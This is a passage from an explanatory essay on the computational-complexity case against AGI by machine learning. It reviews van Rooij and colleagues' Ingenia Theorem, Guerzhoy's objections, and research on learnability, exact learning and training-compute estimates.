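The constant c lies between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the best possible advantage over guessing in the second case is less than 1 in 10^30. Hirahara's theorem implies that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two look easy to tell apart. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition.

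Suppose now that some method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K = k. Chance level is 1/2.
2. Run M on the examples to get a program of at most k bits.
3. Draw fresh examples and count how often that program gives the correct label.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
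5. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

In the first case an adequate program exists, so each run of M finds one with probability at least δ(n). If n = 100 and δ and ε both equal 1/n², about 46,000 runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, and about 3.4 billion fresh examples per run are enough to recognise an advantage of 1 in 10,000. These numbers are large but grow only polynomially with n. In the second case no program of k bits has an advantage large enough to detect, so the test finds nothing. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time using random choices, which nearly all specialists believe is impossible. If they are right, M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia Theorem.

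The proof depends on the size limit. If M could return longer programs, it might find one that labels every input correctly even in the second case, and the procedure would give the wrong answer. In Hirahara's construction, such programs exist and are easy to find. Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as the memory Dr. Ingenia has available, and they point out that buying more memory only gives her a new version of the problem with a larger K. That version has its own hard cases. But more memory does not make a given source of data harder to learn, and it makes Hirahara's sources easy to learn.

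Pseudorandom functions close this gap, assuming that one-way functions exist. Under that assumption, no efficient method learns from every distribution, even without the size limit.

### Inevitability, decoys and assembling a mind from parts

Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that AGI is not inevitable. In their view, anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice must have a procedure that provably finds its target in a realistic amount of time, and the theorem rules out such a procedure.

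Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing AI systems cannot have solved the problem, because engineers made them either with tractable procedures or by stopping an intractable one early. They argue that these systems must therefore be "decoys", which seem human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They cite work from 2023 in which models of speech and language did badly on closer testing, and a finding that abilities which seemed to emerge as models grew were often products of the researchers' choice of metric. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

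Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could tractably model each component ability and tractably put the models together, they would have a tractable way to model the whole, which would contradict the theorem. So either some of the pieces are intractable or the assembly is. Van Rooij and colleagues think the theorem applies directly to abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each of these has to cope with an unlimited range of situations, unlike chess, which has a fixed board and few rules.

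They conclude that cognitive scientists should give up "makeism", the belief that building a mind is a way to explain one. They say computational ideas would remain useful for stating theories precisely and for checking whether a proposed mental process could run in a realistic amount of time.

Some of these conclusions would not follow even if the theorem were about human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations", but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still perform almost perfectly. If 1,000 bits describe a situation, there are about 10^301 possible situations, and a system that erred in one in a billion would be wrong in about 10^292 of them. The researchers also say that scaling up would take astronomical numbers of samples and amounts of time, but the theorem gives reason to expect a shortage of time, not of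 data. When a perfect program of at most K bits exists, the number of examples needed to identify a good one grows only in proportion to K.

The inference that existing systems are decoys is weaker still. According to van Rooij and colleagues, these systems fail even the theorem's low standard. Predicting the next token of human text is one kind of human behaviour, and a blind guess among 2^16 tokens is right once in 65,536 times. By Ord's figures, a language model spends most of its training at about 3 bits per token, which means giving the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 8. The standard concerns what happens as n grows, so no measurement at a single size can show whether a system meets it, but then the theorem cannot show that present systems miss it either.

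### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the central criticism in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof, published the paper in 2026. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour in human situations, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

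The switch occurs in the first step of the procedure, which gives the data from Perfect-vs-Chance to M, a method that learns from human behaviour. M is not guaranteed to work on these data, and if it fails on them, it could still work on human behaviour. Defining M as a method that works on every distribution would repair the step, and the appendix to the original paper does say that M must learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof then holds, but AI-by-Learning becomes the problem of learning any efficient function from examples. It has been well known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some such functions are infeasible to learn.

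A version of the scheduling example illustrates the mistake. Translating schedules into maps proves that no fast method colours every map, because the translation can produce very strange maps. It doesn't prove anything about the map of Europe, which has a fixed layout that schoolchildren can colour. Guerzhoy instead uses the example of SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy when each condition involves only two unknowns, so nobody can call a particular case intractable without examining its structure.

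Guerzhoy also reduces the argument to absurdity. The proof assumes nothing about D except that a computer can sample it, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Either the formal problem fails to capture what "intractable" should mean, or the proof is flawed, or engineers solved an intractable problem. He concedes that the last is remotely possible for ImageNet, so he adds a task that is certainly easy: learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The argument would imply that this task is intractable too.

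The claimed lower bound fails for the same reason. Dr. Ingenia's clean data and free choice of methods make her problem easier than a real engineer's, but she must also handle every distribution, which may make it much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that her problem is never harder overall, which they have not done.

Part of the argument about inevitability still holds. Nobody can prove that a learning method will work on the distribution of human behaviour, because nobody has a precise description of that distribution and the theorem rules out a guarantee covering all distributions. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. But the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of failure, and engineers had no such guarantee for ImageNet either.

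### What a repair would have to supply

Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI by learning is tractable. He thinks someone could conceivably prove it intractable by translating a hard problem into one about genuine human behaviour, but he names three barriers to doing so.

Such a proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour, though varied, is too structured for a proof to avoid this step by treating its distribution as almost arbitrary: natural images have a hierarchical structure, and human chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distribution D must at least be efficiently sampleable, but sources of gibberish that no person would produce also meet that condition.

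Because a program only has to beat chance, the definition of human behaviour matters more. A program that answers "I don't know" in every situation would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour without any learning. If behaviours are strings of 1,000 bits, a random one is almost never acceptable, whereas people could plausibly say "I don't know" in a fair share of the situations they meet, so the program beats chance by a wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues exclude classes that contain only trivial programs, but a class rich enough to express neural networks also contains this program. A theorem about AGI would need a definition under which such a program fails, and a proof that the problem is hard under that definition.

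Guerzhoy's barrier about inductive bias is more fundamental. A learner that favours the right kind of hypothesis may succeed where a blind search would fail, which is why engineers choose the methods they do. In the extreme case, a method could ignore its data and print the algorithm that generates human behaviour. The original paper assumes that this algorithm exists, that it may run quickly, and that Dr. Ingenia is given every method. A tractable method therefore exists for the single distribution of actual human behaviour, though nobody knows what it is.

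In complexity theory, one fixed target always has a fast method with the answer built in, so a problem can be intractable only if it covers many possible targets. A sound version of the theorem would have to either specify a family of possible minds and show that no method learns all of them from their behaviour, or count the resources needed to find the method, which van Rooij and colleagues set at zero. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good inductive bias for AGI, but denies that anyone has proved this mathematically.

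### People who can carry out any algorithm

The most promising repair starts from people's ability to follow the instructions of any program, given pen, paper and enough patience. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention this ability as a reason to think that cognition is as powerful as a general-purpose computer. Some human behaviour therefore consists of the outputs of arbitrary algorithms, including ciphers. If those outputs are infeasible to learn, then so is part of human behaviour.

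Suppose a clerk encrypts messages by hand with AES. If the situation includes the instructions and the key, predicting what the clerk writes requires only carrying out the instructions. One fixed and fairly short program, an interpreter, can do this for every algorithm, and ordinary computers already run such programs. If the situation leaves out the key, nobody can predict the output, so an AGI does not need to predict it to match people. The repair works only if one treats carrying out an algorithm as the same task as inferring it from its outputs, and people can infer algorithms this way only in favourable cases.

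Guerzhoy gives the related example of a one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message. If the training data omit the pad, no learner can predict the encrypted text, but this is not a natural or interesting learning problem. Anyone who proposes a hard subset of human behaviour must show that learning it matters. He also doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. People write down intermediate steps. If the data include those steps, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Perhaps people only carry out algorithms close to ones already known. If the data also contained code for all of those algorithms, the problem would very likely be tractable. He acknowledges that nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general, or shown that it is possible.

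The scoring rule is another problem for this repair, because a program's success is averaged over all situations and a small hard subset hardly affects it. If one situation in a hundred involved encryption with a hidden key, a program that failed in every such situation could still behave acceptably 99 per cent of the time. To make the subset count, a revised theorem would have to require competence in every kind of task. That requirement is closer to what AGI means, but it should not include tasks that people also fail.

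Ordinary human competence may contain something like a hidden key, a large body of settings in the brain that shape everything people do and that no efficient method could recover from their behaviour. Nobody has proved or disproved this. Even if true, it would count against copying people's behaviour from examples, but not necessarily against reaching the same level of ability another way.

### What van Rooij and Guest have said since

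Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in 2026 with *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article for psychologists who want to use AI systems in their research. In Radboud University's announcement of the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeats that training can never bring AI to human-level cognition. She adds that even astronomical resources would not bring companies close, and that the best they can produce is a decoy. The announcement cites the earlier research as support but does not mention Guerzhoy's objection, which van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have answered directly.

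Much of their advice to psychologists holds whether or not the theorem does. Guest points out that sailors had reliable tide tables long before anyone knew what causes tides, so a system that predicts what people will do may still not explain why they do it. She also warns that handing theoretical work to AI could leave researchers stuck in existing theories and deprive future scientists of practice. Both are reasons for caution about using AI as a model of the mind or as a replacement for a scientist, and they would apply even to a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly. But the claim that training cannot produce such a system depends on the proof.

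### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy argues against claims of intractability from the fact that a physical process produced human minds. He concludes that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to accept, since doubt about P ≠ NP is only "somewhat uncommon" among specialists. But the search that produced human minds may also have been a single finite problem, within the resources of a planet but not of engineers.

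The argument applies only indirectly to AI-by-Learning, because evolution worked through differential survival and reproduction, without examples of human behaviour to learn from. But Dr. Ingenia may produce her AI by any means, so she could simulate evolution if she had enough computation.

A child is a closer parallel. Children observe how people behave in various situations, and after about twenty years they behave acceptably in most of them. If cognition is computation, and if the tractable cognition thesis is right, then a child's brain runs a learning procedure that works on human behaviour with modest resources. Dr. Ingenia is given every learning procedure, so she has this one. The parallel is not exact, because children also act and get responses instead of only drawing examples. They also inherit a brain that evolution shaped, so much of the computation may lie in finding the learner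 rather than in the learning. That matches what Rich and colleagues found about mental designs, but the Ingenia Theorem does not include the computation needed to find the learner.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* locates the difficulty here. The post treats AGI design as an optimisation problem in which the designer searches for a program that scores highly on a measure of intelligence. It conjectures that this requires an exponential amount of computation. To reconcile the conjecture with evolution's success, it suggests that the mind consists of a hard module, which appeared in one enormously improbable step, and an easy module, which natural selection could improve gradually. On this account, a crude substitute did the hard module's work in a narrow range of cases before that step.

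On this account, the step happened in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection then quickly adapted the easy module to it. A commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and other supposedly human traits, which would put the step earlier. The post's author admitted to not being very confident about when the step happened, and in a later note called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". If the conjecture is right, engineers would have to extract the hard module from the brain and could improve only the easy one. This would be compatible with the four-premise argument, which rules out creating human-level AI by learning but not by copying the brain.

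Another commenter asked why the same reasoning would not rule out programs for chess or object recognition, much as Guerzhoy asks about ImageNet. The author replied that narrow programs do nothing like Solomonoff induction, while people find patterns that language or logic can express, such as a sequence in which every number is prime. This distinction was reasonable, but it no longer separates people from learned systems so clearly. In Koplow and colleagues' test, leading language models with tools reconstructed hidden logical formulas from examples almost every time. That is evidence against the idea that finding such patterns requires a module that only evolution could produce, by luck. It is weaker evidence against the conjecture as a whole, which concerns general intelligence and how the computation it requires grows.

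### Whether performance can scale up

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" to situations of human complexity. Results from 2025 and 2026 do not look like a plateau. The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. That is a rise of more than sixty points within six months, which anyone who took the March score as confirmation of the theorem would have had to explain.

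METR's time horizons also rose, from about an hour and a half to at least 16 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, so even a model with a long horizon can fail often. The improvement may be larger than these figures show, because METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Sceptics have grounds for distrusting benchmarks in general. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point to test questions that leak into training data, badly constructed tests, and developers who optimise for the score. Their case against AGI differs from van Rooij and colleagues'. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers, especially in *non-ergodic* environments, where even a long record of the past may not represent the future. Van Rooij and colleagues grant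 that a suitable program exists but deny that anyone can find it, so defending one position does not necessarily defend the other.

Benchmark scores can neither refute nor confirm the Ingenia Theorem. The theorem states that no polynomial-time method works for every distribution as n grows without limit, whereas a benchmark samples one distribution at a limited range of sizes. A model with a perfect score could still fail on other distributions or at larger sizes, and one model's score of zero is little evidence about untried methods. Rising scores do count against the further claim that learned systems must remain far from human performance on the tasks people care about, but that claim does not follow from the theorem.

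Researchers also cannot tell from scores alone how the computation required grows with difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of METR's horizon takes ten times more computation. The computation is then polynomial in the length of the task, and going from an hour and a half to 16 hours takes about 2,600 times more. If instead each additional hour takes ten times more, the growth is exponential and the same improvement takes about 3 × 10^14 times more, which no company could have supplied. But an exponential with a smaller base, such as 50 per cent more computation for each additional hour, would require only about 360 times more. That is less than the polynomial requires over this range, and the exponential would require more only on longer tasks. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know the computation behind each result as well as the score, over a much wider range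 of task lengths than METR can currently measure.

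## Why learning can succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case

The hardness proofs cover either every data source of a given type or sources deliberately built around a secret. The case against AGI only has to rule out shortcuts for the tasks people can do, but it has to rule them out for every method. Several known kinds of structure in a problem, and several kinds of outside help, make learning fast even where the worst cases are intractable.

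### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that, averaged over all possible problems, all learners do equally well on unseen cases. Sceptics often cite these "no free lunch" theorems against general-purpose learning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), for example, concludes from them that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies which tasks count.

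*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Every morning someone guesses whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Each rule gets all three guesses right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in the last. If the histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average, so expecting the oatmeal to stay the same works no better than always expecting it to change.

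But if all histories are equally likely, each breakfast is a fair coin toss and earlier breakfasts carry no information about later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. The theorems also hold for learners with unlimited computation, so they cannot show that a learnable task requires too much computation.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the average over all problems is a mathematical tool and not a claim about the world. But he warns that showing real problems are not spread evenly over all possibilities does not justify any particular learner, because a learner does well only if its inductive bias matches the problems it is used on. For example, scientists normally choose the method that did best on held-out data, but over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst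 would succeed just as often. Preferring the usual practice therefore assumes something about the world, though Wolpert notes that nobody has managed to write the assumption down.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that such a match exists. Almost no random data can be compressed. The chance of shortening a string of coin flips by 100 bits or more is at most 1 in 6 × 10^29. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on unrelated subjects, most of the labels shrank to well below their original size. Networks designed for photographs also did well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged into "images" with no spatial meaning. Language models gave more probability to number sequences that short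 formulas generate, even before any training.

However, a short description does not make data learnable. The AES labels also have a short description, the cipher and a 128-bit key, but no known learner can predict them. It is more relevant that trained networks did the compressing, because this means gradient descent found the regularities with a feasible amount of computation.

### Targets that can be learned in stages

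Parity defeats gradient descent because a learner gets no signal until it has the entire secret set. Some functions contain a large parity and also all the smaller ones that lead up to it. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set is the product of its bits. Suppose that each input has 200 bits, that 100 of them matter, and that the learner has to predict

f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀₀

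without knowing which bits these are or in what order they enter. It can start by averaging the product of f and each single bit over its examples. The average is close to 1 for x₁ and close to 0 for every other bit, because different products are uncorrelated. The learner then tests x₁ multiplied by each remaining bit, and only x₁x₂ stands out. Finding all 100 bits this way takes at most 15,050 tests, and 10,000 examples make each average accurate to about 0.1. If the label were only the last term, there would be about 9 × 10^58 sets of 100 bits to consider and no partial result to build on.

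Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and three colleagues called such functions *staircases* in 2021. They proved that a suitable network, trained layer by layer with a form of gradient descent, learns them in polynomial time by combining simple features into more complex ones. In 2023 Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz introduced the *leap*, the largest number of new variables that a learner must discover at once. The function f has a leap of 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and a parity of ten bits on its own has a leap of 10. They conjecture that for functions of a few variables among n, training time grows roughly as n^2 for leaps of 1 or 2 and as n^L for a larger leap L. With n = 1,000, that is about a million steps for a leap of 2, a billion for a leap of 3, and 10^30 for a leap of 10, which exceeds the Grok 4 compute budget. They proved a version of the conjecture for some functions,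 with normally distributed inputs and restrictions on how the training runs.

These results explain how a network can learn a function of many variables without searching through all their combinations: the target itself provides partial feedback along the way. But the theorems assume inputs whose parts are independent of each other, and nobody has measured the leap of a task such as writing a letter. Gradient descent has learned many human tasks, but this is only indirect evidence that their leaps are small.

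### Training on intermediate steps

A parity on its own has no staircase, but a teacher can add one by labelling intermediate results. Suppose the input has 100 bits and the secret set contains 50 of them. For each example, the teacher gives a running total after each secret position, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

| Secret position | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | … | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit at that position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
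| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 |

The learner sees the 100 bits and the running totals, but not the positions. The last total is the ordinary label. Each total differs from the one before it exactly when the new bit is 1, so the learner can find the next position by comparing these changes with each of the 100 bits and keeping the bit that always agrees. A wrong bit agrees on half of the examples on average. With 30 examples, the chance that a wrong bit agrees on all of them in any of the 5,000 comparisons is about 5 in a million. Without the totals, there are about 10^29 possible sets of positions, and a learner that can only query averages, with a tolerance of 0.001, needs about 10^23 queries.

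The totals also help with errors, which make Gaussian elimination fail. If one total in ten is wrong, the change between two neighbouring totals is still right 82 per cent of the time, and about 400 examples are enough to identify every position. Each comparison uses only two totals, so errors do not accumulate.

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that gradient descent can train a network to compute parity in polynomial time if the training data include intermediate results. Their theorem extends to any task that splits into a polynomial number of simple sub-tasks. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a similar result for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The intermediate results correspond to a *chain of thought*, the steps a language model writes out before its answer. Eran Malach showed in 2023 that even a very simple next-token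 predictor can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if its training text contains every step of the computation.

"Any function" includes ciphers. This does not contradict the cryptographic hardness results, because the steps make a cipher easy to learn by revealing the secret key that made it hard. AES, for example, first adds the key to the message, bit by bit. A single worked example that includes the result of this operation therefore reveals all 128 bits of the key, since anyone can subtract the message from the result. But only someone who has the key can write such an example.

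### A language model as the prior

A learner without a teacher can still avoid a blind search if it has a good prior. Enumerating short programs until one fits takes few examples but far too many attempts, because even ten keyboard characters can form about 10^21 strings. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced the enumeration with suggestions from a language model. They gave 100 labelled examples to OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked it for a Python program that could have produced the labels. They collected up to five programs, ran each on 100 further examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They gave the model no feedback between attempts.

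If each suggestion is good with probability p, about 3/p suggestions will include a good one 95 per cent of the time. For p = 0.01 that is 300 suggestions, and the length of the program now matters only through its effect on p. Singhal and colleagues tested 13 tasks with yes-or-no answers, on which guessing scores about 50 per cent. On inputs of length 100, the selected programs scored 100 per cent on ten of the tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, with the best score among 14 other learners, including networks trained on the same 200 examples and language models that answered directly.

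| Task | Selected program | Best other learner |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten unknown positions | 100% | 54.0% |
| Correctly nested brackets of two types | 100% | 54.0% |
| Palindromes | 100% | 87.1% |
| Is the number prime? | 100% | 61.8% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Parity of the SHA-256 code | 50.1% | 54.0% |

Gradient descent failed even with more data. A network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-position parity, fitted its training data perfectly but scored near chance on new inputs.

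Most of these tasks are textbook exercises that GPT-5 had surely seen in training, so the results are weaker evidence about learning unfamiliar rules. Adding 47 to the number before testing whether it is prime lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, to 80.6 per cent. Singhal and colleagues read that score as a sign that the model often discovers structure instead of recalling it. The ten-position parity result is better evidence for this, because the model could not have recalled from textbooks which of the 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of positions was correct and had to work it out from the examples.

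The method failed on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input, even though a program of a few lines can compute these labels with an ordinary software library and could be checked quickly. The examples contain no clue to which function produced them, so the model would have had to guess. On five tables of real data, such as one for predicting people's incomes, the programs did about as well as standard methods. A prior over programs helps most when a short exact rule exists and resembles rules that people have written down.

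### Approximation, typical cases and the human standard

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against the view that complexity theory limits how much AI could achieve, and collects replies to the no-shortcut premise that do not depend on how a learner works. Many hardness theorems concern exact solutions in the worst case, but practical problems rarely require an exact solution or a method that can handle the worst case. The travelling salesperson problem is NP-hard, yet programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest one.

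But approximation does not always help, because the hardness results of Kwisthout and colleagues and of Hirahara also cover approximate answers. The record tours show only that particular large cases can be easy.

The essay adds that engineers can change a problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor. The essay also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, although better code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude. Such speedups help only when a method is already fairly close to feasible.

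The reply most relevant to AGI is that, if P ≠ NP, human brains cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly in general either. The essay quotes Aaronson's remark that machines could overtake people without solving such problems, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than the ones evolution gave us.

lazygraduatestudent and gwern debated this on Reddit. The former, who studies complexity theory, accepted the usual caveats about worst cases but thought that many natural problems really are hard. Working out who would win a game of Go from a random position, with perfect play, may be infeasible even for a computer the size of the galaxy. A program can nevertheless beat every human player, because people cannot work it out either. Gwern replied that random Go positions do not come up naturally, and that people can often control what they cannot predict.

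However, the human standard covers the tasks an AGI would have to do, not the task of building one. People have never built a mind by design, so their abilities are not evidence that building one is easy. lazygraduatestudent also makes this point, listing AGI among things that are possible in principle but might take centuries or millennia to achieve.

### Who supplies the help

The running totals for parity came from a teacher who knew the secret set. GPT-5 made its suggestions after training on an enormous amount of human writing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly describe standard learning methods as procedures that take both data and a hypothesis class, which somebody has to choose. If supplying such help takes as much search as it saves the learner, the total amount of search does not fall.

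Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that an agent can learn efficiently only if it starts with the right building blocks for its environment, and that only slow evolutionary search can find them. To illustrate how long this search takes, he considers an agent that needs 400 million bits of starting information, about as much as some estimates of the useful part of the human genome. Evolution finds these bits in blocks of 30. For each block, it tries all 2^30 possibilities, testing each one by letting an agent live and learn, for up to 25 years once the agent is complete. The tests total 1.7 × 10^17 years of agents' lives, which would take 170 million years with a billion agents living at once.

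The central claim is a hypothesis, and Raj asks whether it could be derived from P ≠ NP. The estimate also depends heavily on the block size, because the number of possibilities doubles with each bit, and nobody knows the right size. If evolution could make progress 20 bits at a time, the total would be almost 700 times smaller, and with 40 bits it would be almost 800 times larger.

Raj's agents also receive no information from anyone else, whereas developers of language models start from what people have already written, including worked proofs, commented programs, and textbooks that go from easy to hard. Evolution and human culture did the search that produced this material, so engineers don't have to repeat it. Whether AGI is feasible depends on how much computation is still needed, which could be a small amount even if the total, including that earlier search, is enormous.

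Human writing records only some of the intermediate steps that a model could learn from. People often publish a result without the false starts that led to it, and nobody can write down how they recognise a face. Some abilities can be learned without these steps, since networks learned to classify photographs from labels alone. Original research is more difficult because good records of the thinking behind it are scarce. A model can generate its own steps, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but only for problems that it already solves sometimes.

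### Right on average and right every time

Most learners are designed to be accurate on average over data like those they trained on. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong aim for general intelligence, because a general system has to reason deductively, where one wrong step can invalidate a deduction, and because its developers cannot know what inputs it will meet. György and colleagues therefore want researchers to pursue *exact learning*, which means being right on every well-formed input. This is equivalent to being perfectly accurate on every possible distribution of those inputs.

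An example from György and colleagues shows how much harder it can be to learn a function exactly than to learn it well on average. Two functions each take a string of 100 bits, read as two 50-bit numbers. The first outputs 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and the second outputs 1 only if it is strictly greater. They differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 random inputs. A learner that confuses them is still right on almost every random input, but no learner can reliably tell them apart from fewer than about 10^15 random examples. They also prove that standard networks trained by gradient descent need about this many examples in this particular case, because such networks have no built-in preference for one label over the other.

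A teacher can again change the result. If the learner always draws the boundary as far as possible from both classes, 202 well-chosen examples are enough to teach it any function of this type exactly. But the teacher has to know the function to choose the examples.

As evidence about real systems, György and colleagues cite studies in which language models failed at counting, simple ciphers and elementary word problems. In one 2024 test, GPT-4 produced acceptable travel plans 0.6 per cent of the time. György and colleagues acknowledge that newer models avoid many of the reported failures, but note that people keep finding similar new ones. Models have done much better in some later tests, at least when they could run programs, as in Koplow and colleagues' test with hidden formulas.

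György and colleagues ran their own experiment on small logic puzzles from two different generators, with rules such as "if frail then grumpy". Earlier work had found that a network could be nearly perfect on puzzles from one generator and still fail on those from the other. They trained a network on one generator's puzzles with every deduction written out. Its accuracy was 1.0, after rounding, on that generator's puzzles and 0.999 on the other's. Writing out the steps removed almost all of the failure, but the network still did not learn the exact rule for solving the puzzles.

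An accuracy of 0.999 is higher than most people would achieve on a long series of such puzzles. AGI means doing what people can do, and people make mistakes in deduction, so exactness is a stricter standard than AGI requires. Exactness would matter more in long tasks, because if a project needs 1,000 deductions in a row and each is right with probability 0.999, they are all right only 37 per cent of the time unless something catches the errors. People deal with this by checking their work and using calculators, and a learned system can do the same. György and colleagues reply that the system still has to translate ordinary language into a form that a calculator or proof checker accepts. They cite a 2025 system that translated mathematics correctly 76 per cent of the time on familiar material and 46 per cent on unfamiliar material. They add that even a rare mistake is unacceptable if it could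 be catastrophic. That is a strong safety reason to want exact systems, but it does not show that AGI is infeasible, and they believe that exact learning is possible.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, achieved exact learning for several algorithms. They trained small networks to control a device that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded what a hand-written expert program read, wrote and did at each step, but not its internal state. For binary addition, 25 records of adding numbers with at most three digits were enough. The best networks then added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The hardest of these sums took about 50 million consecutive correct actions.

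Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run any program written on its grid. It trained on 75 records of five programs with inputs of at most five symbols. Without further training, it then ran those programs and five new ones on inputs of up to 500 symbols. Papazov and colleagues extracted a simple step-by-step controller from each of several trained networks. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that these controllers are correct for inputs of every length, and the researchers checked the proofs. Whether the networks themselves are exact depends on further assumptions, which the researchers could test but not prove.

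The training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns, so this result was not guaranteed. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers for binary arithmetic that match the expert on every input of the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. Most of the larger networks in one set of runs avoided these false solutions, although they were large enough to represent them. This suggests that gradient descent has a useful bias towards rules that keep working on longer inputs, but nobody has yet explained its source. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also achieves exact results with specially prepared data, in this case a set of binary instructions constructed for each algorithm.

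These experiments show that learning by gradient descent can be exactly right. But in each of them somebody already had the algorithm and used it to prepare the training data, so they do not show that exactness is possible without such help. Even records of an expert's actions are not always enough. Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that no method can learn every controller of this type from a polynomial amount of such records, because the valid inputs may never reveal some of the expert's rules.

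## How the compute needed to learn a task is estimated

Researchers estimate how many operations it takes to learn what people can do, because no theorem gives the number. They either extrapolate from existing models or compare machine learning with brains and evolution. Their estimates range from about 10^24 to about 10^41 FLOP.

### Counting what a training run used

For a finished language model, the computation follows roughly from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

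training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then passes the error back through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

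The rule agrees with published totals. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, as Epoch AI reports. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the estimate. If the model with 10^12 parameters used a tenth of them for each token, its training would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

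Companies now rarely publish N or D, so outsiders can estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they reach and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both methods leave out failed experiments before the final run. The 6ND rule also leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other and to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Its main limitation is that it counts the compute used in one run, which may be far more or far less than the task requires.

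### Scaling laws

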